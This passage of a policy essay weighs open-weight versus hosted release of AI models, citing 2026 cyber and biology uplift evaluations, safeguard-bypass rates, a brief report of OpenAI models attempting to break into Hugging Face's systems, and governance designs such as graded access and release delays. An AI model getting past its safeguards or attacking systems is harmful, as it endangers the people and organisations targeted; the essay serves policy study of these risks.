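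Independence from government would matter at least as much as it does in broadcasting. A minister who could choose a model's training examples could change its answers about an election, and users might find this harder to notice than a biased news bulletin because each of them gets a different answer. Publishing the training data and the intended values, as the Apertus team does, would help outsiders check for this kind of interference. Councils like ZDF's could oversee whatever isn't published.

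A public AI service would have to guard against misuse by its users, a problem that broadcasters do not have. The BBC decides what goes into every programme, but people can ask a model for things its makers never intended, such as malware, so the service would need to watch for dangerous requests. A hosted model also receives its users' questions about their health, debts and politics, whereas a broadcaster need not know who is watching. Few people would confide in a state chatbot if the police could read their conversations at will, so the law would have to keep those records from the rest of the government unless a court ordered access.

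## Proliferation and misuse of shared models

A public service that runs its own model can refuse a request for malware and close the account that sent it, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither. Many people who want to share AI widely would therefore still withhold the weights of the most capable models.

One argument against publishing some models is that they give real help to people who want to cause grave harm, especially by breaking into computer systems or making dangerous viruses. Once a developer has published such a model, nobody can recall the weights or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. On this argument, the developer should not publish if defenders can't adapt before attackers take advantage.

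Few people dispute the claims about recall and safeguards. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, accepted both but recommended against immediate restrictions. The dispute is over how much the models help people who misuse them and whether defenders can keep up.

### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors proposed that studies of open models measure marginal risk, the harm that sharing a model adds to what people could already do without it. A model may explain how to write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, but so do many websites. To estimate marginal risk, researchers have to identify a threat, find out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then measure what the model adds. Most of the studies that Kapoor and co-authors reviewed had skipped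 some of these steps.

NTIA adopted the same approach in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restricting them in future, and it advised the government to keep measuring how far these models trailed closed ones.

Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what people are assumed to be able to do already. If five laboratories have equally dangerous models and one publishes its weights, the other four can truthfully say that publishing theirs would add little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can also add up. If each new open-weight model raised the number of successful attacks by 10%, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases there would be 2.6 times as many attacks (1.1¹⁰).

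*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing tools. It proposes basing precautions on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with the lightest precautions for models well below it. That makes sense while the frontier is fairly safe. But if frontier models were dangerous six months ago, an open-weight model that trails them by six months is dangerous too, and attackers can use it without the filters on closed models.

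### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually take ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

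AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. In the main test, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

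The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than a well-run company's network. But AISI did not try to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. Its results also could not show whether open-weight models would catch up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

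The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At list prices, a full attempt on the main network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 on tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices help defenders check a lot of code, but they also let attackers try many times and keep only the attempts that work.

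### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later in July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and AISI's main simulated network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores.

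| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but was far behind on the hardest work. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports the same pattern: K3 was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks, but solved nothing in the company's hardest set of challenges.

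The government results were preliminary, and K3's overall rating came from ExploitBench alone. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal would therefore get K3's full ability but would have to use the American models with their safeguards on, so the practical difference between them is smaller than the table suggests.

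K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at this work because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, which contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If this speculation is right, filters on a hosted model also limit what distillers can learn from it.

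Such limits did not hold open-weight models back for long. In August, Z.ai announced that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

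Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their findings. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is slightly further behind the frontier than the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests. On either estimate, defenders had well under a year between the first closed model with these abilities and an open-weight one.

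### Misuse so far

Tests show how a model could help an attacker, but there are still few documented cases of serious attacks using open-weight language models. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials reported malware that prompted an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands and then ran them. They linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military hackers. The malware used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off the malware's access.

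The clearest record of harm comes from image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. It believed offenders mostly used open-weight software, which they could run and adapt privately.

Closed models have also helped attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the attacks because they ran on its own service, and it closed the accounts. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, perhaps nobody would have known that AI was involved. Documented cases of attackers using open-weight models are therefore scarce partly because these models are hard to monitor.

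In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, yet more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thinks that even publishing Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing the disaster some people predicted. After serious flaws came to light in October, including those in PHP, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it. A couple of months is a short test, since attackers may take time to adopt a new tool and have good reason to hide their best methods. But large-scale destruction would be hard to hide, so the prediction of an immediate catastrophe was wrong.

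### Two experiments with novices

Biology has better experiments on what AI adds. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual biology filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic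 sequence.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that combined the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

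AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

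The contrast suggests that in mid-2025 AI could supply much expert knowledge but far less hands-on laboratory skill. Both studies used models now well over a year old. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* notes that the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well. People can now download much stronger models than those Hong's participants used. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

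The novices also had to carry out every step themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design tools on their own, which could help skilled people, as well as beginners, do more. A trial with novices would not detect that danger.

The evidence has changed considerably since NTIA's 2024 report. In cybersecurity, open-weight models now clearly increase what an unskilled attacker can do, although most of the proof comes from tests. In biology, controlled studies have shown a large effect on knowledge and perhaps a modest one on laboratory work, but they provide little evidence about today's models.

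### The debate of July 2026

These findings were published during a political argument over Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions on laboratories it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using the Chinese models.

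On 24 July, Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions, which 235 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but joined over the weekend. In the passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, the signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They also argue that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services that people need to run open-weight models, so they also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

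Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments, who would ignore the ban. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

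Each of those measures would also slow Anthropic's competitors, although the tests would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation. Tests before release would also miss some risk, because others can retrain a published model or connect it to new tools.

Moonshot published K3's weights on the day of Amodei's reply. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that this let developers everywhere, including in the United States, copy and modify the model. No ban had followed by 24 September, when *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) was still urging the government not to prohibit open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and other American companies published more open-weight models that autumn.

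Amodei and the letter's signatories disagreed most clearly about whether broad access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. The answer may well be different for software than for biology.

### Attack and defence in software

Software defenders have some natural advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open-weight models can do this work too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

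Wide access matters most to defenders whom a company would not think to invite into an exclusive security programme. The unpaid programmer who maintained XZ Utils would have been an unlikely candidate for one, and foreign organisations had to wait for Mythos 5 after the United States had restored access for Americans. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to fight off an attempt by OpenAI models to break into its systems. A company under attack can use a downloaded model immediately, without needing a supplier to approve its account or risking that filters will block its analysis of malicious code.

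But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until users install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how dangerous this delay is. Mozilla often publishes repairs to the code of its Firefox browser before they reach users. Working from these repairs, GLM-5.3 built attacks that could steal files from people who merely visited a web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

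Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The Firefox research cost over $100,000 in total, so the first successful attack cost far more than $1,000. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the latest attacks relied on. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until the repairs are ready and then distribute them faster. They make no claim about who benefits more overall.

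Defenders therefore gain a lot from getting a model first. Suppose, as a rough example, that they can find and repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week. After two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, about 90% would remain. After 20 weeks, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's weights, about 36% would remain (0.95²⁰). Hospitals and factories with old equipment might never install the repairs, while attackers could use the remaining flaws immediately.

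In software security, wide access to models probably helps defenders in the long run, provided they have had several months' head start and can distribute patches quickly. The period just after a big jump in ability is much more dangerous. The evidence supports delaying the release of models that make such a jump more strongly than it supports keeping them secret forever.

### Attack and defence in biology

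No one can quickly protect everyone against a new virus. Amodei fears that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Covid vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first approvals based on large trials still came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's sequence, and billions of people waited longer for a dose.

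Attackers also face serious difficulties because they need equipment, materials and practical skill. Most of Hong's novices failed even at their harmless version of the work. Governments can make attacks harder without controlling AI, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Better ventilation and early detection would protect people even against viruses that nobody has designed yet. None of these barriers is complete, however, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

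Biological defence also depends less on everyone having the model. Millions of organisations must maintain their own software, but relatively few laboratories and companies develop vaccines or detect new diseases. A steward could vet those groups and give them hosted access. This would exclude some useful researchers, particularly in poorer countries, and Indonesia's dispute over bird-flu samples shows how badly such exclusion can damage cooperation. But most of the defensive benefit would remain.

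A model that gave substantial practical help with dangerous viruses would be a poor candidate for publication, even if publishing it also helped thousands of honest scientists. It is uncertain whether any current open-weight model gives that much help.

### The danger of concentrated control

Keeping dangerous weights secret leaves their power with whoever holds them. When the US government suspended Fable 5, a single order cut off users worldwide. A company's staff or a government could also use a secret model against other people. For several months in 2026, the few companies and agencies with Mythos Preview could find software flaws that most others could not. They apparently used it mainly for defence, but a less scrupulous holder could have used it to spy on competitors or political opponents.

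Amodei worries about criminals misusing AI, but he worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. Whether Chinese companies publish other models hardly affects that danger. Elected governments can abuse AI too, as Anthropic evidently feared when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance.

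Publishing a model's weights limits how long anyone can keep a capability to themselves, but it doesn't make everyone equally powerful. A government with 100,000 chips can use the same weights to monitor far more people than a newspaper with eight chips can warn. The leading laboratories can also keep a stronger model unpublished. Open weights therefore protect people better against losing access to a model than against a powerful opponent.

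Sharing models too widely or too narrowly could be a permanent mistake. Nobody can take back weights once they are published or stolen, and a consortium with many members would find theft harder to prevent. A parliament could in principle break up a monopoly, but perhaps not after the monopolist had used its models to gain control over the parliament. That danger is much harder to measure than hacking ability because researchers can't run a trial of it, but that doesn't mean it is small.

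### Making open weights safer

Some research aims to make publishing models less dangerous. Because people can undo the training that teaches a model to refuse requests, developers may do better to keep it from learning dangerous material. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models learned much less about the subject but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They were also much more resistant than models with earlier safeguards to attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

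The models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a question, so an agent that can search the web might find what the model lacks. They were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and larger models may be able to infer more of the missing information.

Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the company AE Studio. It aims to confine certain knowledge to a separate part of the model, so that a developer could leave that part out of the published version and offer the complete model only to approved users.

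Such methods should work better for biology than for cybersecurity. A model can be very useful to most people without being able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. But finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and repairing them, so removing that skill would ruin the model for many users. This difference is fortunate in one respect, because defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology.

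*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* considers a range of such methods and concludes that combining them could reduce risks substantially, though nobody knows how effective each will be. Developers currently have little incentive to share what they learn about managing these risks, which is another provision problem.

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would also share safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It would pay only for finished models that met the standards, so developers would have to find the money for training first and would bear the loss if their safeguards failed the tests.

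## Shared control with graded access, tested against Ostrom's principles

A community could keep a frontier model's weights secret at first, let people use the model on the community's computers, and publish the weights later. Suppose an elected council runs a model this way for a consortium of countries, universities and hospitals. Anyone may use the model with filters that block dangerous requests. Organisations that pass a check get fewer filters for the work they do. A few researchers may examine and fine-tune the weights inside a secure computing centre. The council publishes the weights when the model tests below a risk threshold or after a fixed delay.

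AI companies already do much of this, but without the elections.

### What DeepSeek and Anthropic do already

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four risks. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it one of three levels, according to ChinaTechNews.

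| Level | Ability in the field | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete its standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse how close the model comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, test it without the hosted service's filters, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
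| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | Document a safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek grades each field separately, so a model with a middling overall score could still be too good at hacking to publish, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

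DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. The staff who test a model must work independently of those who manage its release. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a margin was adequate.

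The comparison with other open-weight models also creates a loophole. If a careless competitor published a very strong model, DeepSeek could publish any weaker model after its standard checks, even one that would have needed the committee's approval before. That is reasonable if attackers can already do everything they want with the competitor's model, but it lets the least careful developer determine how strong a model DeepSeek can publish without approval.

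Anthropic keeps its weights secret and grades access to its models' answers. When it launched Fable 5 in June, filters sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happened in under 5% of sessions and says the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. The current versions of Fable and Mythos are still a single model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

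### What would make either arrangement a commons

Both companies write their own rules, so neither arrangement is a commons. To make its arrangement one, DeepSeek would have to let the people who depend on its models choose most of the ethics committee's members, give the committee the power to change the three levels, and give up its own power to withdraw the policy alone. The users would also need some say over what DeepSeek builds next. Otherwise they would only decide when to release the models it chose to build.

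Anthropic would have to let its users elect the body that decides who qualifies for Mythos and what Fable refuses to do, and give that body the final decision on appeals. Users would still not fully control access, because the US government also has a say in who can use these models. Mayer Brown reports that in June, officials decided which "trusted partners" would regain access to Mythos 5 first.

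Neither company has much reason to give up these decisions, especially if its investors object. A government could require a company to give users a vote in return for computing power or a large contract. A consortium could instead license a model from a company and set its own rules for graded access, provided the licence let the consortium keep running the model after a dispute.

### Three designs and eight principles

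The table compares graded access with two simpler designs. It assumes that the consortium's members elect the people who run a hosted model, and that the published weights come with a permissive licence.

| Ostrom's principle | Published weights | One shared hosted model | Graded access with delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | None, since anyone can keep a copy | Account holders | A separate boundary for each grade, until publication |
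| Fair contributions | Users owe nothing | Fees or quotas tied to use | Fees for early access, nothing for older weights |
| Collective choice | Users control their own copies but not the next model | Members vote on the rules of use | Members also vote on the grades, the risk threshold and the delay |
| Monitoring | Almost none | The operator can check all use | The operator can check all use of unpublished models |
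| Graduated sanctions | A lawsuit, if anyone can find the user | Warning, lower quota, suspension | The same, plus a move to a lower grade |
| Quick settlement of disputes | Ordinary courts | An appeal panel | An appeal panel with more cases to hear |
| Recognition by governments | A government can stop the next release but not recall the last one | One order could close the service | One order could close the service, but people would keep the older weights |
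| Smaller units within larger ones | Many separate projects without common rules | Possible, if several countries host the model | National bodies can check applicants under common rules |

Four of these rows largely decide whether a community can govern a dangerous model. Boundaries come first, because a council can't supervise people it doesn't know. Published weights have no boundary, and a hosted model's boundary is only as good as its identity checks. The resellers who opened thousands of false Claude accounts show how easily people can get past simple checks. Graded access lets the council save its strictest checks for organisations that want the filters off, while a student who wants help with an essay would need only an ordinary account.

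Hosting also makes monitoring possible. Ostrom's irrigators paid their own guards, whereas a company's safety team answers to the company. A consortium's members could appoint the monitors and have someone else inspect the monitors' work. They could also set logging rules for each grade of access, keeping detailed records of unfiltered security research and deleting ordinary conversations after a few days. With only one grade, the council would have to watch everyone closely or give nobody the unfiltered model.

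Someone who loses access to the hosted model can still use the latest published weights, so a suspension hurts more when the delay before publication is longer. By Mozilla's estimate of how fast models improve, weights three months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 69% as long as those the newest model can handle, and weights six months behind about 47%. A long delay therefore gives members more reason to obey the rules, but a criminal who needs the model for a single attack may not care about losing the account afterwards.

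Collective choice depends on who writes the rules, and no technical design guarantees it. Anthropic could satisfy most of the graded-access column without giving its users a vote. In a consortium, the important votes would be on who qualifies for each grade, which test results make a model too dangerous to publish, and how long to wait. Voting only on prices and quotas would give members little control.

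On these four rows, one shared hosted model does about as well as graded access, and its operator can always monitor use. Graded access does better when a government closes the service. An order like the one of June 2026 would cut people off from the newest model, but hospitals and companies with their own computers could keep running older weights. That protection is the best reason to accept that nobody can monitor a model after its release.

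### How long to wait

Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by L months, and the consortium waits d months after launch to publish its model's weights. If that model matches the frontier at launch, the public gets weights of that quality L − d months sooner than it otherwise would, or no sooner if d is at least L.

A delay also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can download the model. This head start ends as soon as anyone publishes equally good weights, so it lasts for d or L months, whichever is shorter. The table uses an L of 5 months and the same assumption as before, that defenders repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week.

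| Delay before publication | Wide availability comes forward by | Defenders' head start | Flaws remaining when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 5 months | None | 100% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | 51% |
| 6 months | 0 months | 5 months | 33% |

For the first five months, each month of delay gives defenders another month but makes the public wait a month longer for access. A sixth month doesn't help defenders, because other developers have already published by then. A consortium that waits six months might still be worth having, since its weights would be a reserve in case companies stopped releasing theirs.

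The formula overstates the benefit of a consortium that can't match the frontier. If its model were two months behind at launch, other developers would publish an equivalent three months later, so with even a three-month delay the consortium would publish no sooner than they would.

It also treats ability as a single quantity, but Epoch AI estimates that the lag in hacking ability is longer than average, at about six or seven months. A three-month delay would make general ability public two months earlier than otherwise, and hacking ability three or four months earlier. Even a six-month delay could make hacking tools public up to a month early. The council can't publish the harmless abilities first, because all the abilities are in the same file, so it would have to base the delay on the most dangerous one or train a separate version for release.

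Distillation would shorten the lag, so the head start might be shorter than the table suggests. Other developers could train on the model's answers while the consortium offered hosted access, and they could build directly on the weights once they were published.

Other developers might also change their plans. If they stopped trying to keep up because people could rely on the consortium, the lag without it might grow from five months to eight. With a three-month delay, the consortium's benefit under the formula would be five months, but the public would get new weights only two months earlier than before the consortium existed. People would also have fewer alternatives if it failed. A competitor might instead publish sooner to win users before the consortium released its weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese companies give weights away and sell the services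 around them, so they have a commercial reason to hurry. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

### A clock or a risk threshold

A fixed delay is easy to check and hard to abuse, but it would eventually force the council to release a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. A risk threshold avoids this, but it would let the council keep a model forever by repeatedly calling it too dangerous.

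The consortium could publish each model after a set delay unless two-thirds of the council voted to wait another six months and gave public reasons. Publishing earlier would require the same majority.

*Responsibility follows control* argues that governments should need extraordinary evidence to block a release, although it accepts that nobody can undo a release. It would allow blocking only for serious dangers that product safeguards and usage rules could not prevent in time. That standard is sensible for governments, which would be stopping other people from publishing their own work. It is too strict for a council deciding whether to release its own model, at least in biology, where defence is slow and a mistaken release could kill many people.

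The members would also have to agree in advance which test results count as dangerous. American officials already test frontier models before release, but a commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises the lack of a published standard linking their findings to particular restrictions. A consortium could write one. It might hold back any model that completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in more than one of ten attempts, a restriction Kimi K3 would have narrowly avoided. The council would have to revise the limit as defences improved and developers learned to train for the test.

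### Unfair gates, closed clubs and careless outsiders

Identity checks tend to favour established institutions. A bank's security team can provide company records and a lawyer's letter, while the unpaid programmer who maintains a widely used library may have neither. Open-source foundations could vouch for these programmers. Applicants would also need published criteria, a decision by a fixed date, and a right to appeal to someone outside the office that rejected them. Scientists who use dbGaP, the American genetic database, have complained about the lack of an effective appeal.

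National bodies could check applicants more easily than a central headquarters could, because officials in Nairobi, for example, probably know Kenyan laboratories better than officials in Brussels do. But a government might turn away its critics, so applicants should also be able to apply directly to the consortium.

Even organisations that were approved fairly may have a reason to keep others out. A security company, for example, can charge more for finding flaws if its competitors can't use the same model. If only approved organisations could vote, they might make entry harder or lengthen the delay to protect their advantage. People with ordinary accounts should therefore elect a good share of the council, and the founding agreement should fix the normal delay so that a simple majority cannot extend it. Delayed release also helps, because outsiders eventually get the model without needing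 the members' approval.

The objection about outsiders is harder to answer. If another developer publishes equally capable weights, the consortium's restrictions inconvenience honest applicants and stop few attackers. This is a realistic prospect because the leading Chinese open-weight models are at or near the frontier, according to a commentary in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. The commentary reports that their share rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

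Still, a rule can be useful without binding everyone. While the consortium's model is ahead of every open-weight one, keeping its weights secret gives defenders time, whatever other developers do later. Once an outside model catches up in one field, the council should promptly review its restrictions in that field. It should be slow to assume that the outside model has caught up in others, since a model that matches the consortium's at programming may be much less capable in virology.

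### What European law requires of open models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to give regulators and other companies the usual technical documentation. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Models with "systemic risk" do not get this exemption. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if it plans to give the weights away. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was close to the threshold. A consortium that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations would use ten times the threshold amount.

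The Act does not ban publishing such a model or require a delay, but the developer must keep the risk acceptable and can't rely on a hosted service's filters once people have the weights. Graded access would give a consortium time to gather evidence that publication was safe.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A hosting company could obey within hours, but a recall would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. Fines have little effect on a foreign developer with no business in Europe.

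Users keep some responsibilities. ChinaTechNews points out that organisations subject to the AI Act may have to test DeepSeek's weights themselves before using them in high-risk work.

US federal law imposes no equivalent duties, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, whether their weights are open or closed. A separate commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open-weight models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks.

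### How far American export controls reach

American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, according to the Harvard Law Review. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. An American developer can therefore probably publish its weights worldwide without a licence, although in June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from even answering foreigners' questions.

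While a cautious consortium waits to publish its model, a government can order it to keep the model from foreigners, but once the weights are public there is little left to control. A developer that fears being shut down therefore has a reason to release its weights early, even though the government should want it to wait.

Export controls could also complicate sharing unpublished weights among members. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to a model's weights, unlike an answer to a prompt, probably counts as a release of technology. If the United States imposed controls on the model, an American laboratory in the consortium might need a licence to send a backup copy to Canada. Training and storing the model in Europe would reduce this risk but not remove it. A later administration could revive the abandoned rule, which would have covered some weights trained abroad on chips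 made with American technology.

A second article in Lawfare argues that the government wanted to control dangerous answers, such as ones that might help with a cyberattack, as well as the weights. It adds that whether concern about such answers could justify a ban on all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked. A consortium that could show that its filters reliably blocked such answers at the ordinary grade might therefore have a stronger case in court for keeping that grade open.

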